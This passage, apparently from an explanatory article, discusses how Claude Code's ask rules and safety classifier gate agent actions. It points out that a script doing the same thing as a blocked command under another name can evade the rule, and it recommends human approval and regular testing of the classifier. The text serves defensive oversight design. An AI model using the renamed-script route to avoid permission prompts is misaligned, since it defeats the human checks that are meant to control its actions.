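Developers have to set up part of this division themselves. In Claude Code, an ask rule guarantees a prompt for any command that matches it, but it checks only the command as written, so a script that does the same thing under another name could run without a prompt. The classifier might recognise the script's effect, but this is less certain. For the most serious actions, it is safer to withhold the agent's access to the live system until a person approves, because rewording a command can't get around that limit.

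The automated check also needs testing. An organisation can run thousands of known-bad requests through it overnight, which would take years with a human reviewer. The organisation should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. Claude Code's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now uses Sonnet 5 by default, so the 17% miss rate Anthropic measured for the earlier version may no longer apply.
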